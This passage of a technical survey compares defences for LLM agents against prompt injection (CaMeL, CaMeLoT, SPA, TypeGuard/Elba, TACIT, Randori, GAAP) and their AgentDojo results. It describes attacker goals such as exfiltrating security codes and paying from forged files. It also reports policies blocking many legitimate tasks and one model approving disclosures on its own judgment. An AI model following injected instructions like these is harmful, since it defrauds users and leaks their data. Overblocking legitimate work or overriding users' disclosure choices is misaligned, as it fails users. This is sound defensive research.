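email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The function `query_ai_assistant` calls the quarantined model, and `EmailAddress` is the format of the answer. The rule is

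AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

which means that whenever the plan sends a direct message, the recipient must be trusted. There are no branches, so the state machine is a single line of five states:

| State | What CaMeLoT records |
|---|---|
| start | no tool has run |
| read the channel | `messages` is untrusted |
| call the quarantined model | `email` is quarantined-model output, the lowest rank |
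| send the message | the recipient is `email`, so it is untrusted |
| end | not relevant to this rule |

The fourth state breaks the rule, and nuXmv returns the path that leads to it. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before reading any messages. CaMeL on its own would refuse the same message only after reading the channel and calling the quarantined model.

The feedback to the planner model is also safer than the errors in a retry loop, because no tool has run and the counterexample therefore can't contain an attacker's text or reveal a secret. But repair is safe only to the extent that the checker's rules are complete, and Girrens and Wang don't allow repair in SPA.

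### How far CaMeLoT agrees with CaMeL

Nikolaou and colleagues first measured how many of CaMeL's own policies they could check before a plan runs. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated messaging, banking, travel and office software. They could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects, including the rule that a new password must be trusted. The other six depend on facts known only during the run. This count covers trust but not confidentiality. CaMeLoT does not model who may read a value, so it matches CaMeL's confidentiality rules only where the data is public.

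Labelling what tools return was harder. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for 24 of the 46 tools without side effects. For the other 22, trust can depend on details such as who wrote an entry. CaMeLoT marks a value as untrusted if the plan's text does not show whether it can be trusted.

Both systems then attempted all 97 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner model and no injected instructions. A plan that the system allowed passed if it did what the user wanted and failed if it did something else.

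| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| both pass | 42 |
| both fail | 22 |
| both block | 17 |
| only CaMeLoT passes | 9 |
| only CaMeL passes | 7 |

Excluding the 22 tasks where the planner model wrote a plan that didn't work, CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on 59 of 75 tasks and disagreed on 16. Nikolaou and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to CaMeL blocking calls because of facts known only during the run, such as who may read a file. That explanation fits the nine tasks that only CaMeLoT passed. Six of the seven tasks that only CaMeL passed were in the office suite, where CaMeLoT could decide the trust status of only 1 tool in 14. CaMeLoT probably blocked those six because it treated undecided values as untrusted.

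The experiment measures how often the two checks agree rather than how well they stop attacks. No task contained an attack, so every blocked plan was an attempt at a legitimate request. The results also suggest that the extra check could reduce the number of tasks completed. CaMeL alone completed 49 tasks, but only 42 passed both checks. Repairs might have recovered some of the other seven, but they were turned off, except that the planner model got one chance to replace an operation that CaMeLoT did not support.

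### Rules about the whole plan

CaMeLoT can also check rules that no single call can break. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules for an agent in a security operations centre, the team that responds to alerts about possible break-ins. They started from a safe plan that investigates an alert, confirms which computer is affected, opens a ticket, requests approval, disconnects the computer from the network and closes the ticket. They made seven unsafe versions of this plan by hand, one for each rule.

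CaMeLoT caught all seven. For comparison, they built a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only taint and in which two tools refused untrusted input. It caught one. They had deliberately chosen rules beyond the reach of policies that look at one call at a time, so they expected this result, and it says little about how often such mistakes occur. It also does not show that all of these rules need static analysis. The last column of the table shows whether an interpreter could stop the unsafe plan in time if it simply kept a list of past calls:

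| Rule | Unsafe plan | Simplified tracker | List of past calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm the computer before disconnecting it | disconnects first | missed | sufficient |
| get human approval before a drastic action | skips approval | missed | sufficient |
| open a ticket before a drastic action | acts first | missed | sufficient |
| never disconnect directly after scanning attachments | disconnects next | missed | sufficient |
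| disconnect the computer at some point | never disconnects | missed | not sufficient |
| resolve or escalate every ticket | leaves a ticket open | missed | not sufficient |
| never block an untrusted network address | blocks an address from the quarantined model | caught | needs labels |

Two of the plans leave out a required step. An interpreter can't detect the omission until the plan has ended, and refusing a call would not add the missing step. Rules that require a step to happen, known as liveness properties, are the clearest reason to check a plan before it runs.

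In four more tests, the planner model wrote the unsafe plans itself, for example after a user in a hurry told it to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught all four, and the tracker caught none. The users' requests made these plans unsafe, so the labels did not flag them.

Some rules depend on what the user wants. If an injection makes an agent stop early, the agent breaks no general policy but leaves the task unfinished. CaMeLoT can have a model extract requirements from the request, such as "after A, B must follow". The model only fills in a fixed set of templates, and ordinary code turns them into formulas. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues had models write the formulas directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced entirely valid ones for 96 tasks. GPT-4.1 nano did so for only 12, mostly because it invented names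 for tools and facts.

### A language with six kinds of step

CaMeLoT derives labels from data dependencies and treats literals as trusted. The rules that Nikolaou and colleagues describe don't add a condition's label to the statements inside a branch. Under those rules, the plan that pays the rent if an email says it is due would pass a check that the recipient and amount are trusted.

SPA's check covers this case. Its planner model writes the plan as structured data in the JSON format instead of Python, using only six kinds of step:

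| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | loads a stored result from an earlier request |
| `tool` | calls a tool |
| `q-llm` | calls the quarantined model |
| `display` | shows something to the user |
| `condition` | runs one of two lists of steps |
| `loop` | runs a list of steps for each element of a collection |

Without the explanations that SPA also requires for each call to a tool or the quarantined model, the rent plan could look like this:

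```
tool       get_latest_email()                  -> email
q-llm      "Is the rent due?" with email       -> due
condition  due equals "yes"
    then:  tool send_money(to="landlord", amount=900)
    else:  nothing
```

The arguments can be variables, parts of variables, literals, or lists and records made from these. The language has no arithmetic, user-defined functions or formatted strings, so a mistake like CaMeL's string fault can't occur. Each condition makes a single comparison, so the planner model has to nest conditions to express "and" or "or".

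Girrens and Wang check the plan in one pass from top to bottom, with a program-counter label pc that starts as the label of the user's request. For a step that uses the variables x₁ to xₙ, they compute

label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

For a tool call, this label must not exceed the limit the developer set for the tool. At a condition, the checker adds the condition's label to pc and checks both branches. In the rent plan, `due` has the label {U}, so `send_money` gets {U} too. If the tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan, even though the payment would not run if the email said that no rent was due. If a `display` step is forbidden, SPA hides the item but still runs the rest of the plan.

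One pass is enough because a plan can't assign to a variable twice, and variables created inside a branch or loop don't exist outside it. The Fenton-Denning program, which leaks a secret through assignments it skips, can't be written in this language. Loops are simpler as well. Consider this Python:

```python
for item in items:
    send_email(to=recipient, body=item)
    recipient = address
```

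If `recipient` starts trusted and `address` is untrusted, the first email is acceptable and the second is not. A checker that analyzed the loop only once would miss the problem, so it would have to repeat the analysis until the labels stopped changing. In SPA, labels cannot change between passes in this way.

### Letting a compiler reject the plan

Some programming languages already use types to check every program before it runs. A type describes what kind of value an expression has, and the compiler rejects a program that uses a number where a tool needs a list. According to *LACUNA* (2026), which presents an agent system in Scala, ordinary types control the shape of an action but not its authority, meaning the effects it may have and the data it may use. Two other systems also include authority in their types.

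Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, present TypeGuard, which has the model write programs in Haskell. A later version of the paper calls the system Elba. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography, and every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The agent may search, sort and filter as it likes, but it must not invent an entry. The developer provides three functions with types along these lines:

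```haskell
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The first function takes search text and returns paper identifiers. The second takes an identifier and returns a trusted entry. The third accepts only a trusted entry and writes it to the file. `Trusted` works like a label, but the compiler checks it before the program runs. The code that creates a `Trusted` value is hidden inside the developer's library, so the model's program can obtain one only by fetching it from DBLP.

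The model could still write a program that bypasses the library and adds an invented entry with `writeFile`, Haskell's general function for writing files. The type `BibIO` prevents this. In Haskell, a function's type shows whether it can affect anything outside the program. `writeFile` has the effect type `IO`, but the developer requires the program to have type `BibIO`, which allows only the three functions above and pure computation. The compiler rejects any program that contains `writeFile`, and the model receives the error and tries again.

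These types guarantee that every entry is genuine, but not that the file contains the right entries. If the program uses an untrusted text to decide which papers to include, whoever wrote that text can influence the choice. This influence is called an implicit flow, and `Trusted` does not track it.

For general information flow, TypeGuard uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs, including labels that depend on the data. Before the run, the compiler's type checks ensure that the program can act only through LIO's functions, so it can't bypass the tracking. During the run, LIO raises an error if, for instance, the program reads an untrusted web page and then attempts an action that requires trusted data.

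TypeGuard also doesn't need a complete plan. A program can read some data and then have the model write another program, which the compiler checks against the same type or a stricter one. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds when a model writes parts of the program, as long as each part passes the type check before it runs.

### Secrets in a sealed container

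*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which uses Scala 3. TACIT represents permissions as ordinary values called capabilities, such as an object that allows access to one folder. Scala's experimental capture checking feature records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that writes to the file `f` has `f` in its type, while a pure function has an empty set of capabilities.

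TACIT places secret data in a container called `Classified`. A program can process the contents with the container's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions:

```scala
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(text => text.length)               // accepted
key.map(text => { f.write(text); text })   // rejected: uses f
```

The first function computes a length, which stays inside a new `Classified` container. The second would copy the secret to a file, and the compiler rejects it without running anything. If the program prints a classified value, the user gets the real text on a separate channel, while the planner model receives only a row of asterisks. A plan can also send classified text to a trusted local model, which returns its answer in a container too.

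This design handles branches without a program-counter label. Only code inside `map` can branch on the secret, because code outside can't open the container. The code inside has no effects, and its result stays sealed. A hostile planner model therefore can't copy a PIN digit by digit, as it could under an interpreter that tracked only data flow. Odersky and colleagues assume the planner model is hostile, but their guarantee does not cover side channels such as computation time. They also represent errors as ordinary values, so a program can put them in a container instead of revealing the cause of a crash.

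TACIT gives less protection against untrusted data. Injected text can still influence what the agent does if the agent has a capability for the action. If an agent may email anyone and the document isn't classified, the types would not stop it from sending the document to Carol's address. TACIT also enforces some limits only while the program runs. The types can restrict a program to files in one folder, but TACIT checks the actual path during the run and stops the program if the path leads outside that folder. If a program may start an outside command, the types don't restrict what that command does.

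### What the checks cost

CaMeLoT leaves out the conditions of branches and loops, so it considers runs that can't happen. Suppose a plan confirms and disconnects a computer only when an alert is serious:

```python
if severity == "high":
    confirm_host(host)
write_report(alert)
if severity == "high":
    isolate_host(host)
```

Either both conditions are true or neither is. CaMeLoT treats each branch as a free choice, so it includes a path that skips the confirmation and still disconnects the computer, and it rejects the plan. The planner model can fix this by putting both calls in one branch, but the repair takes another model call and makes the plan no safer. Nikolaou and colleagues consider such false alarms acceptable because checking a plan takes much less resources than running it, and a false alarm often requires only one round of repair.

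CaMeLoT also can't analyse some operations that CaMeL's interpreter can run, including changes to an existing list. It shows that a useful check is possible on restricted Python, despite the objections of Tallam and Miller, but it relies on coarse approximations and occasional rewrites. SPA's language avoids both problems by allowing much less. For example, it can't add two numbers, so a plan has to call a tool or the quarantined model to do that.

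Models needed few retries even in less familiar languages, including Scala with capture checking, which is rare in their training data. In tests of simulated customer service with three models, between 0.3% and 8% of the Scala programs needed a retry, and most of those compiled after one or two. Odersky and colleagues mention ordinary slips, such as a missing escape before a dollar sign. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Haskell programs needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed to produce a program that compiled within the limit. Preparation takes more work, since somebody has to describe each tool with types that capture the policy. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines, and each customer service domain needed a few hundred more.

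### When to combine them

Dynamic tracking alone is a good choice for short plans that only read data until the last step. If the interpreter refuses that step, the agent has wasted some time but left nothing half done. Static checks can't replace dynamic tracking for rules that depend on actual readers or authors.

Checking a plan before it runs is more valuable when the plan has several effects. If a plan books a flight and then tries to email the itinerary to an untrusted address, the interpreter blocks the email only after the agent has paid for the flight. Static analysis can reject the plan before either step. Only static analysis can find a missing final step before the plan runs. An interpreter can also use static analysis to account for assignments in branches it skips.

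In a combined system, the static check can be more lenient than CaMeLoT. If the plan's text doesn't show whether a recipient will be trusted, the checker can let the plan start, and the interpreter will apply the same rule with the real label. This would avoid blocking safe plans, and the interpreter would still refuse any call that breaks the rule. Some plans would again stop halfway, though, so the checker should remain strict where an earlier step can't be undone. It also has to remain strict for rules that the interpreter doesn't enforce, such as the requirement to close every ticket.

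## What tests on agent benchmarks show

Researchers have tested most of these systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nikolaou and colleagues used for CaMeLoT. Almost every attack fails with policies on, but nearly all of the same attacks also fail with policies off, so the results are better evidence of the policies' drawbacks than of their protection against attacks.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

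Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Example task | Example goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | count today's appointments | email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | invite Dora, whose address is on her website | send Alice a phishing link |
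| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | pay the bill in a text file | send the attacker as much money as possible |

Pairing every task with every goal in the same suite gives 629 test cases. Version 1.2.2 has 949, because the workspace suite grew from 240 pairs to 560.

The environments contain placeholders where outsiders could write, such as the body of an email. For each test case, the benchmark fills them with text meant to achieve the attacker's goal. The standard text is an "important message" telling the agent to complete another task before the user's. A variant called `tool_knowledge` includes the exact tool calls that would achieve the goal.

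Ordinary code scores each run. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, using the agent's answer and a comparison of the environment before and after the run. Another checks whether the attacker reached their goal, for instance whether money arrived in their account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs the attacker's tasks as if the user had requested them, to check that an agent can complete them.

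Both scores matter, because an agent that refused every tool call would resist every attack and be useless.

### The banking comparison

Garby and colleagues tested their agent Randori on the banking suite. For each model, they ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack (48 runs) and three times with each of the nine attacks (432 runs). They also re-ran CaMeL on two of the three models, with its policies on and off. Some CaMeL runs with attacks did not complete, so its totals are smaller and vary from column to column.

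Garby and colleagues divide the 144 task-attack pairs into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task should never contain, such as a payment when the user wanted a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, a plan for the task could contain every call that the attacker needs, so label tracking could make a difference. The table gives 95% intervals:

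| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks resisted, 97 pairs | Attacks resisted, 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75% ± 18.9) | 281 of 432 (65% ± 6.7) | 291 of 291 (96.2–100%) | 139 of 141 (90–99.8%) |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75% ± 20.0) | 274 of 432 (63.4% ± 6.8) | 291 of 291 (96.2–100%) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
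| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6% ± 22.0) | 257 of 432 (59.5% ± 6.2) | 291 of 291 (96.2–100%) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 (62.5% ± 24.2) | 260 of 432 (60.2% ± 7.2) | 291 of 291 (96.2–100%) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 (54.2% ± 23.3) | 243 of 432 (56.2% ± 6.8) | 291 of 291 (96.2–100%) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
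| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7% ± 23.4) | 96 of 135 (71.1% ± 7.7) | 98 of 99 (94.4–99.8%) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8% ± 21.4) | 104 of 144 (72.2% ± 7.4) | 240 of 241 (95.3–99.9%) | 138 of 141 (88.9–99.6%) |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 70 of 233 (30% ± 8.1) | 97 of 97 (96.1–100%) | 134 of 134 (92.4–100%) |
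| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 148 of 357 (41.5% ± 7.9) | 216 of 216 (96.2–100%) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |

Three runs of the same pair are not independent, so Garby and colleagues base the intervals for resistance on the number of pairs. If all n pairs resist, the lower limit is n / (n + 1.96²), which is 92.4% for 47 pairs. Even a perfect score of 141 out of 141 runs is therefore compatible with one attack in 13 succeeding.

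The intervals for completed tasks are wide because there are only 16 tasks. They are consistent with Garby and colleagues' conclusion that Randori matches CaMeL without policies, but also with a substantial gap. Under attack with MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 59.5% of tasks and CaMeL without policies completed 72.2%, and the two intervals barely overlap. The intervals under attack are probably too narrow, because they treat the 144 pairs as independent even though each task appears in nine of them.

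The clearest difference is between Randori and CaMeL with policies on. CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with either model. Endorsement accounts for part of the difference. Without endorsement, Randori completed six fewer tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and five fewer with MiMo-v2.5, but it still completed 26 with MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 18. Randori's looser rules may explain much of the rest. There is no result for GPT-5.2 without endorsement.

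### Attacks that fail without any labels

With its policies off, CaMeL still fixes the plan in advance and keeps tools away from the quarantined model, but it doesn't block calls based on labels. In the 47 pairs where tracking could matter, this version resisted all 141 attacks with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. Policies could therefore have prevented at most three successful attacks in 282 runs. Turning the policies on reduced completed tasks from 66 to 36 out of 96.

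The wording of the attacks is a likely reason. An AgentDojo injection asks the model to carry out an additional task, which a quarantined model can't do without tools. A generic injection isn't designed to exploit an existing payment call, which would require making the quarantined model return a particular account number when the plan asks for one.

Even among the 97 pairs, one attack per model succeeded against CaMeL without policies, both times on a task to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner model had written a loop that sent each instruction to a tool, so the plan contained calls that the task didn't need. Whether an attack belongs among the 97 therefore depends on the plan the model writes.

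Results from other suites are similar. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own system, Elba (formerly TypeGuard), on the Slack suite with four recent models. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks with every model, even with policies off. Elba does not fix a plan in advance, and its subagents can read outside data and call tools, so without policies its perfect score must come mostly from the models ignoring the injected text.

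Girrens and Wang recorded four successful attacks in 949 runs of SPA without its flow checks. All four were on the same file-reading task in the banking suite.

### What policies cost in completed tasks

SPA's flow checks eliminated those four successes, but the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of runs, mostly because of untrusted tool results. Girrens and Wang used one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and one type of attack.

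Another test used the 97 tasks rewritten as conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests need stored results from earlier ones. The checks had a similar effect there, reducing the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. When an earlier request had saved a suitable labelled result, the later plan retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with checks on and 95.4% with checks off.

SPA completed fewer tasks in an optional mode that protects the planner from malicious tool descriptions. In this mode, the planner uses the user's request to invent the tools it needs, and a later step matches them to the installed ones. Even without flow checks, SPA completed only 14.1% of tasks, because the matching failed in about three quarters of runs.

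On the Slack suite, Garby and colleagues quote an earlier result for TypeGuard of 15 out of 21 tasks with policies off and 8 with policies on. Zhou and colleagues' revised paper reports these numbers, again out of 21:

| Model | Elba, policies off | Elba, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
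| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

When a model reads untrusted data, Elba lets it keep only the privileges appropriate to the data's source, whereas CaMeL checks the labels of values.

Zhou and colleagues also compared CaMeL's normal and strict modes and found differences of no more than 4%. The labels that strict mode adds for control dependencies seem to have prevented few additional tasks here, but the policies had already blocked most tasks, so few were left for strict mode to block.

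Writing programs does not seem to be the main cause of these losses. Odersky and colleagues compared ordinary tool calls with typed Scala programs. On simulated customer service, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with Scala. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the one model they tested solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary calls. On AgentDojo, their system TACIT completed between 40% and 69% of tasks, depending on the suite and model.

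Stanley and colleagues found that GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an agent with no protection. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require unexpected extra steps, it did 10% worse. But they ran both benchmarks as if the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't count tasks that would fail because the user refused one. On their own set of 20 tasks, where they enforced permissions, GAAP completed two fewer than the unprotected agent.

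### Why the figures do not form a ranking

CaMeL's results vary widely with the model. It completed 1.4% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini-high, according to figures that Odersky and colleagues take from the CaMeL paper. Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on GPT-5.6 Sol but ran CaMeL on the older GPT-5, because CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with the newer model.

The tests also cover different tasks and define a successful attack differently. Randori's results come from 16 banking tasks and Elba's from 21 Slack tasks, while SPA was tested on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. GAAP's tests count only disclosures of private data as successful attacks, whereas an AgentDojo attack can succeed by getting the agent to book the wrong hotel.

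Comparing the same system with its checks on and off avoids many of these problems. Adding up the results for each system gives the following:

| System and suite | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on | Share of completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, all suites | 53.0% | 29.0% | 45% |
| CaMeL, banking, two models | 66 of 96 | 36 of 96 | 45% |
| Elba, Slack, four models | 64 of 84 | 37 of 84 | 42% |
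| CaMeL, Slack, four models | 61 of 84 | 20 of 84 | 67% |

These losses depend on the developers' rules as well as the tracking, but they are large enough to suggest that many ordinary requests require an agent to act on data that a strict integrity rule would reject.

### Tests where protection made a difference

To measure what policies prevent, a test needs attacks that would otherwise succeed. Zhou and colleagues created such a test by forcing Elba's subagents to obey. Normally, a subagent receives a task along with the data it should process. In this test, whenever the data contained an injection, the system removed the task and passed on only the data, so the subagent treated the attacker's instruction as its own task. Each model faced the 105 attacks seven times:

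| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425/735 | 735/735 | 523/735 | 351/735 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460/735 | 735/735 | 557/735 | 312/735 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621/735 | 735/735 | 558/735 | 338/735 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540/735 | 735/735 | 494/735 | 294/735 |

Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. This is much better evidence for the policies than the ordinary benchmark gives, since neither version of Elba lost a run there.

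The Elba test does not transfer directly to plan interpreters, because Elba's subagents have tools and a quarantined model has none. An equivalent test for CaMeL would make the quarantined model return whatever value suits the attacker. CaMeL's policies would then have to stop a wrong account number in an otherwise correct plan.

Odersky and colleagues tested whether an agent would leak secrets while working on a software project with a folder of API keys and confidential documents. The agent faced 120 combinations of tasks and injections, plus 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. Neither of the two models tested revealed any secrets when they were kept in TACIT's sealed containers. Without the containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Most of these leaks followed a user's request, so a defence against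 injected text alone would not catch them.

The containers did not reduce task success, which was 99.2% for Sonnet with them and 83.3% without them. Odersky and colleagues suspect that the lower figure is partly an artefact, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. The test protected only one folder, so most of the agent's work was unrestricted.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of their 20 tasks. Every attack succeeded on at least one task against the unprotected agent, and none succeeded against GAAP. Five sometimes succeeded against an agent whose tool calls another model had to approve, and five sometimes succeeded against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for each request. Stanley and colleagues did not test CaMeL's security, partly because they would have had to put their private data in its prompt.

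### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo warns against relying on a fixed set of attacks, because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. The benchmark lets others add attacks aimed at a specific defence. Zhou and colleagues make the same point with GPT-Red, an automated attacker from OpenAI that consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

The forced-obedience test covers part of this problem. It assumes the attacker has already found wording that works, so better wording would not help them. But it keeps the attacker's goals fixed and does not include a search for harmful actions that the rules would allow.

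An attacker who understood the interpreter would look for such actions. That attacker could exploit both Randori's unchecked recipients for scheduled payments and CaMeL's string fault, which the benchmark's fixed attacks did not expose.

### Paying whatever the file says

Attacks succeeded in only 2 of Randori's 1,296 runs under attack. Both runs used GPT-5.2 and the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a payment request of their own.

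Suppose the file is `bill.txt`, and compare an honest version with a forged one. The planner model writes the plan before reading either, so the plan is the same. In both runs the recipient comes from `bill.txt`, so the dependency graph and the labels are the same too. A rule that takes only these as its input has to give the same answer twice:

decision(plan, graph, labels of the honest file) = decision(plan, graph, labels of the forged file)

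The interpreter either allows both payments or blocks both. More precise tracking would not help, because the interpreter already records the dependency correctly in both cases. Noninterference for integrity requires that changing an untrusted file never changes the payment, but the user has asked for a payment based on the file's contents.

Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack. It also blocks three banking tasks that need a file's contents for a trusted action, even when there is no attack. Two of those tasks are difficult for Randori even with endorsement. With endorsement, the plan removes the label that could have stopped the payment, and the result depends on how the models handle the forged text.

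Telling the two files apart requires other information. If the file store recorded who last edited `bill.txt`, the two versions could have different source labels, and an ordinary rule could accept only one. This would not help with bills from outside, since a supplier and a fraudster are both outsiders. A list of known payees would work for regular bills, and for a new payee the agent could show the user the account number before paying.

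The same problem appears in other evaluations. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in the CaMeL paper was a payment directed by a document, which CaMeL's developers consider outside their threat model.

A scoring error in AgentDojo's travel suite accounts for TACIT's only recorded failure in 1,926 trials. A user asked TACIT to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and AgentDojo counted the other hotel's name as a success for the attacker. Girrens and Wang found that AgentDojo had counted two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plans. In Zhou and colleagues' forced test, AgentDojo wrongly counted visits to a fixed web address as successful attacks in 29 of 2,940 runs, and their table corrects for this.

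### Time, tokens and questions to the user

Agents that plan ahead generate much more text. Stanley and colleagues measured the following totals for the 97 AgentDojo tasks. Providers charge for models by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word.

| Agent | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.09 million | 0.04 million | $6.68 |
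| GAAP | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.22 million | 0.53 million | $21.96 |
| GAAP with plans in Python | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 million | 1.03 million | $35.88 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5 | 1.78 million | 1.01 million | $12.38 |

CaMeL's cost was low only because GPT-5 has a lower price per token. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, its tokens would have cost about $39. Much of GAAP's extra output is branches that never run, because the planner model has to prepare for several possible outcomes.

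GAAP averaged 188 seconds per task across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, compared with 28 seconds for the unprotected agent. Model calls took nearly all of this time, so a faster interpreter would hardly help. Elba took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls a model for new code after reading data.

Programs can also save tokens. In 100 tasks that required compiling bibliographies, an ordinary agent with a search tool used about 65 times as many input tokens as Elba and four times as many model calls. The ordinary agent also got 19 of its 1,002 citations wrong, while all 925 of Elba's were correct.

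GAAP also takes up the user's time. Over 100 tasks, it made an average of 1.5 requests per task for permission or data, compared with 3.8 when it could not store permissions. One task required 57 requests without stored permissions and 7 with them. A real user might get more requests, because 80 of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20 and could reuse their permissions. Conseca made only 0.2 requests per task, but often because it decided on its own that a disclosure was safe.
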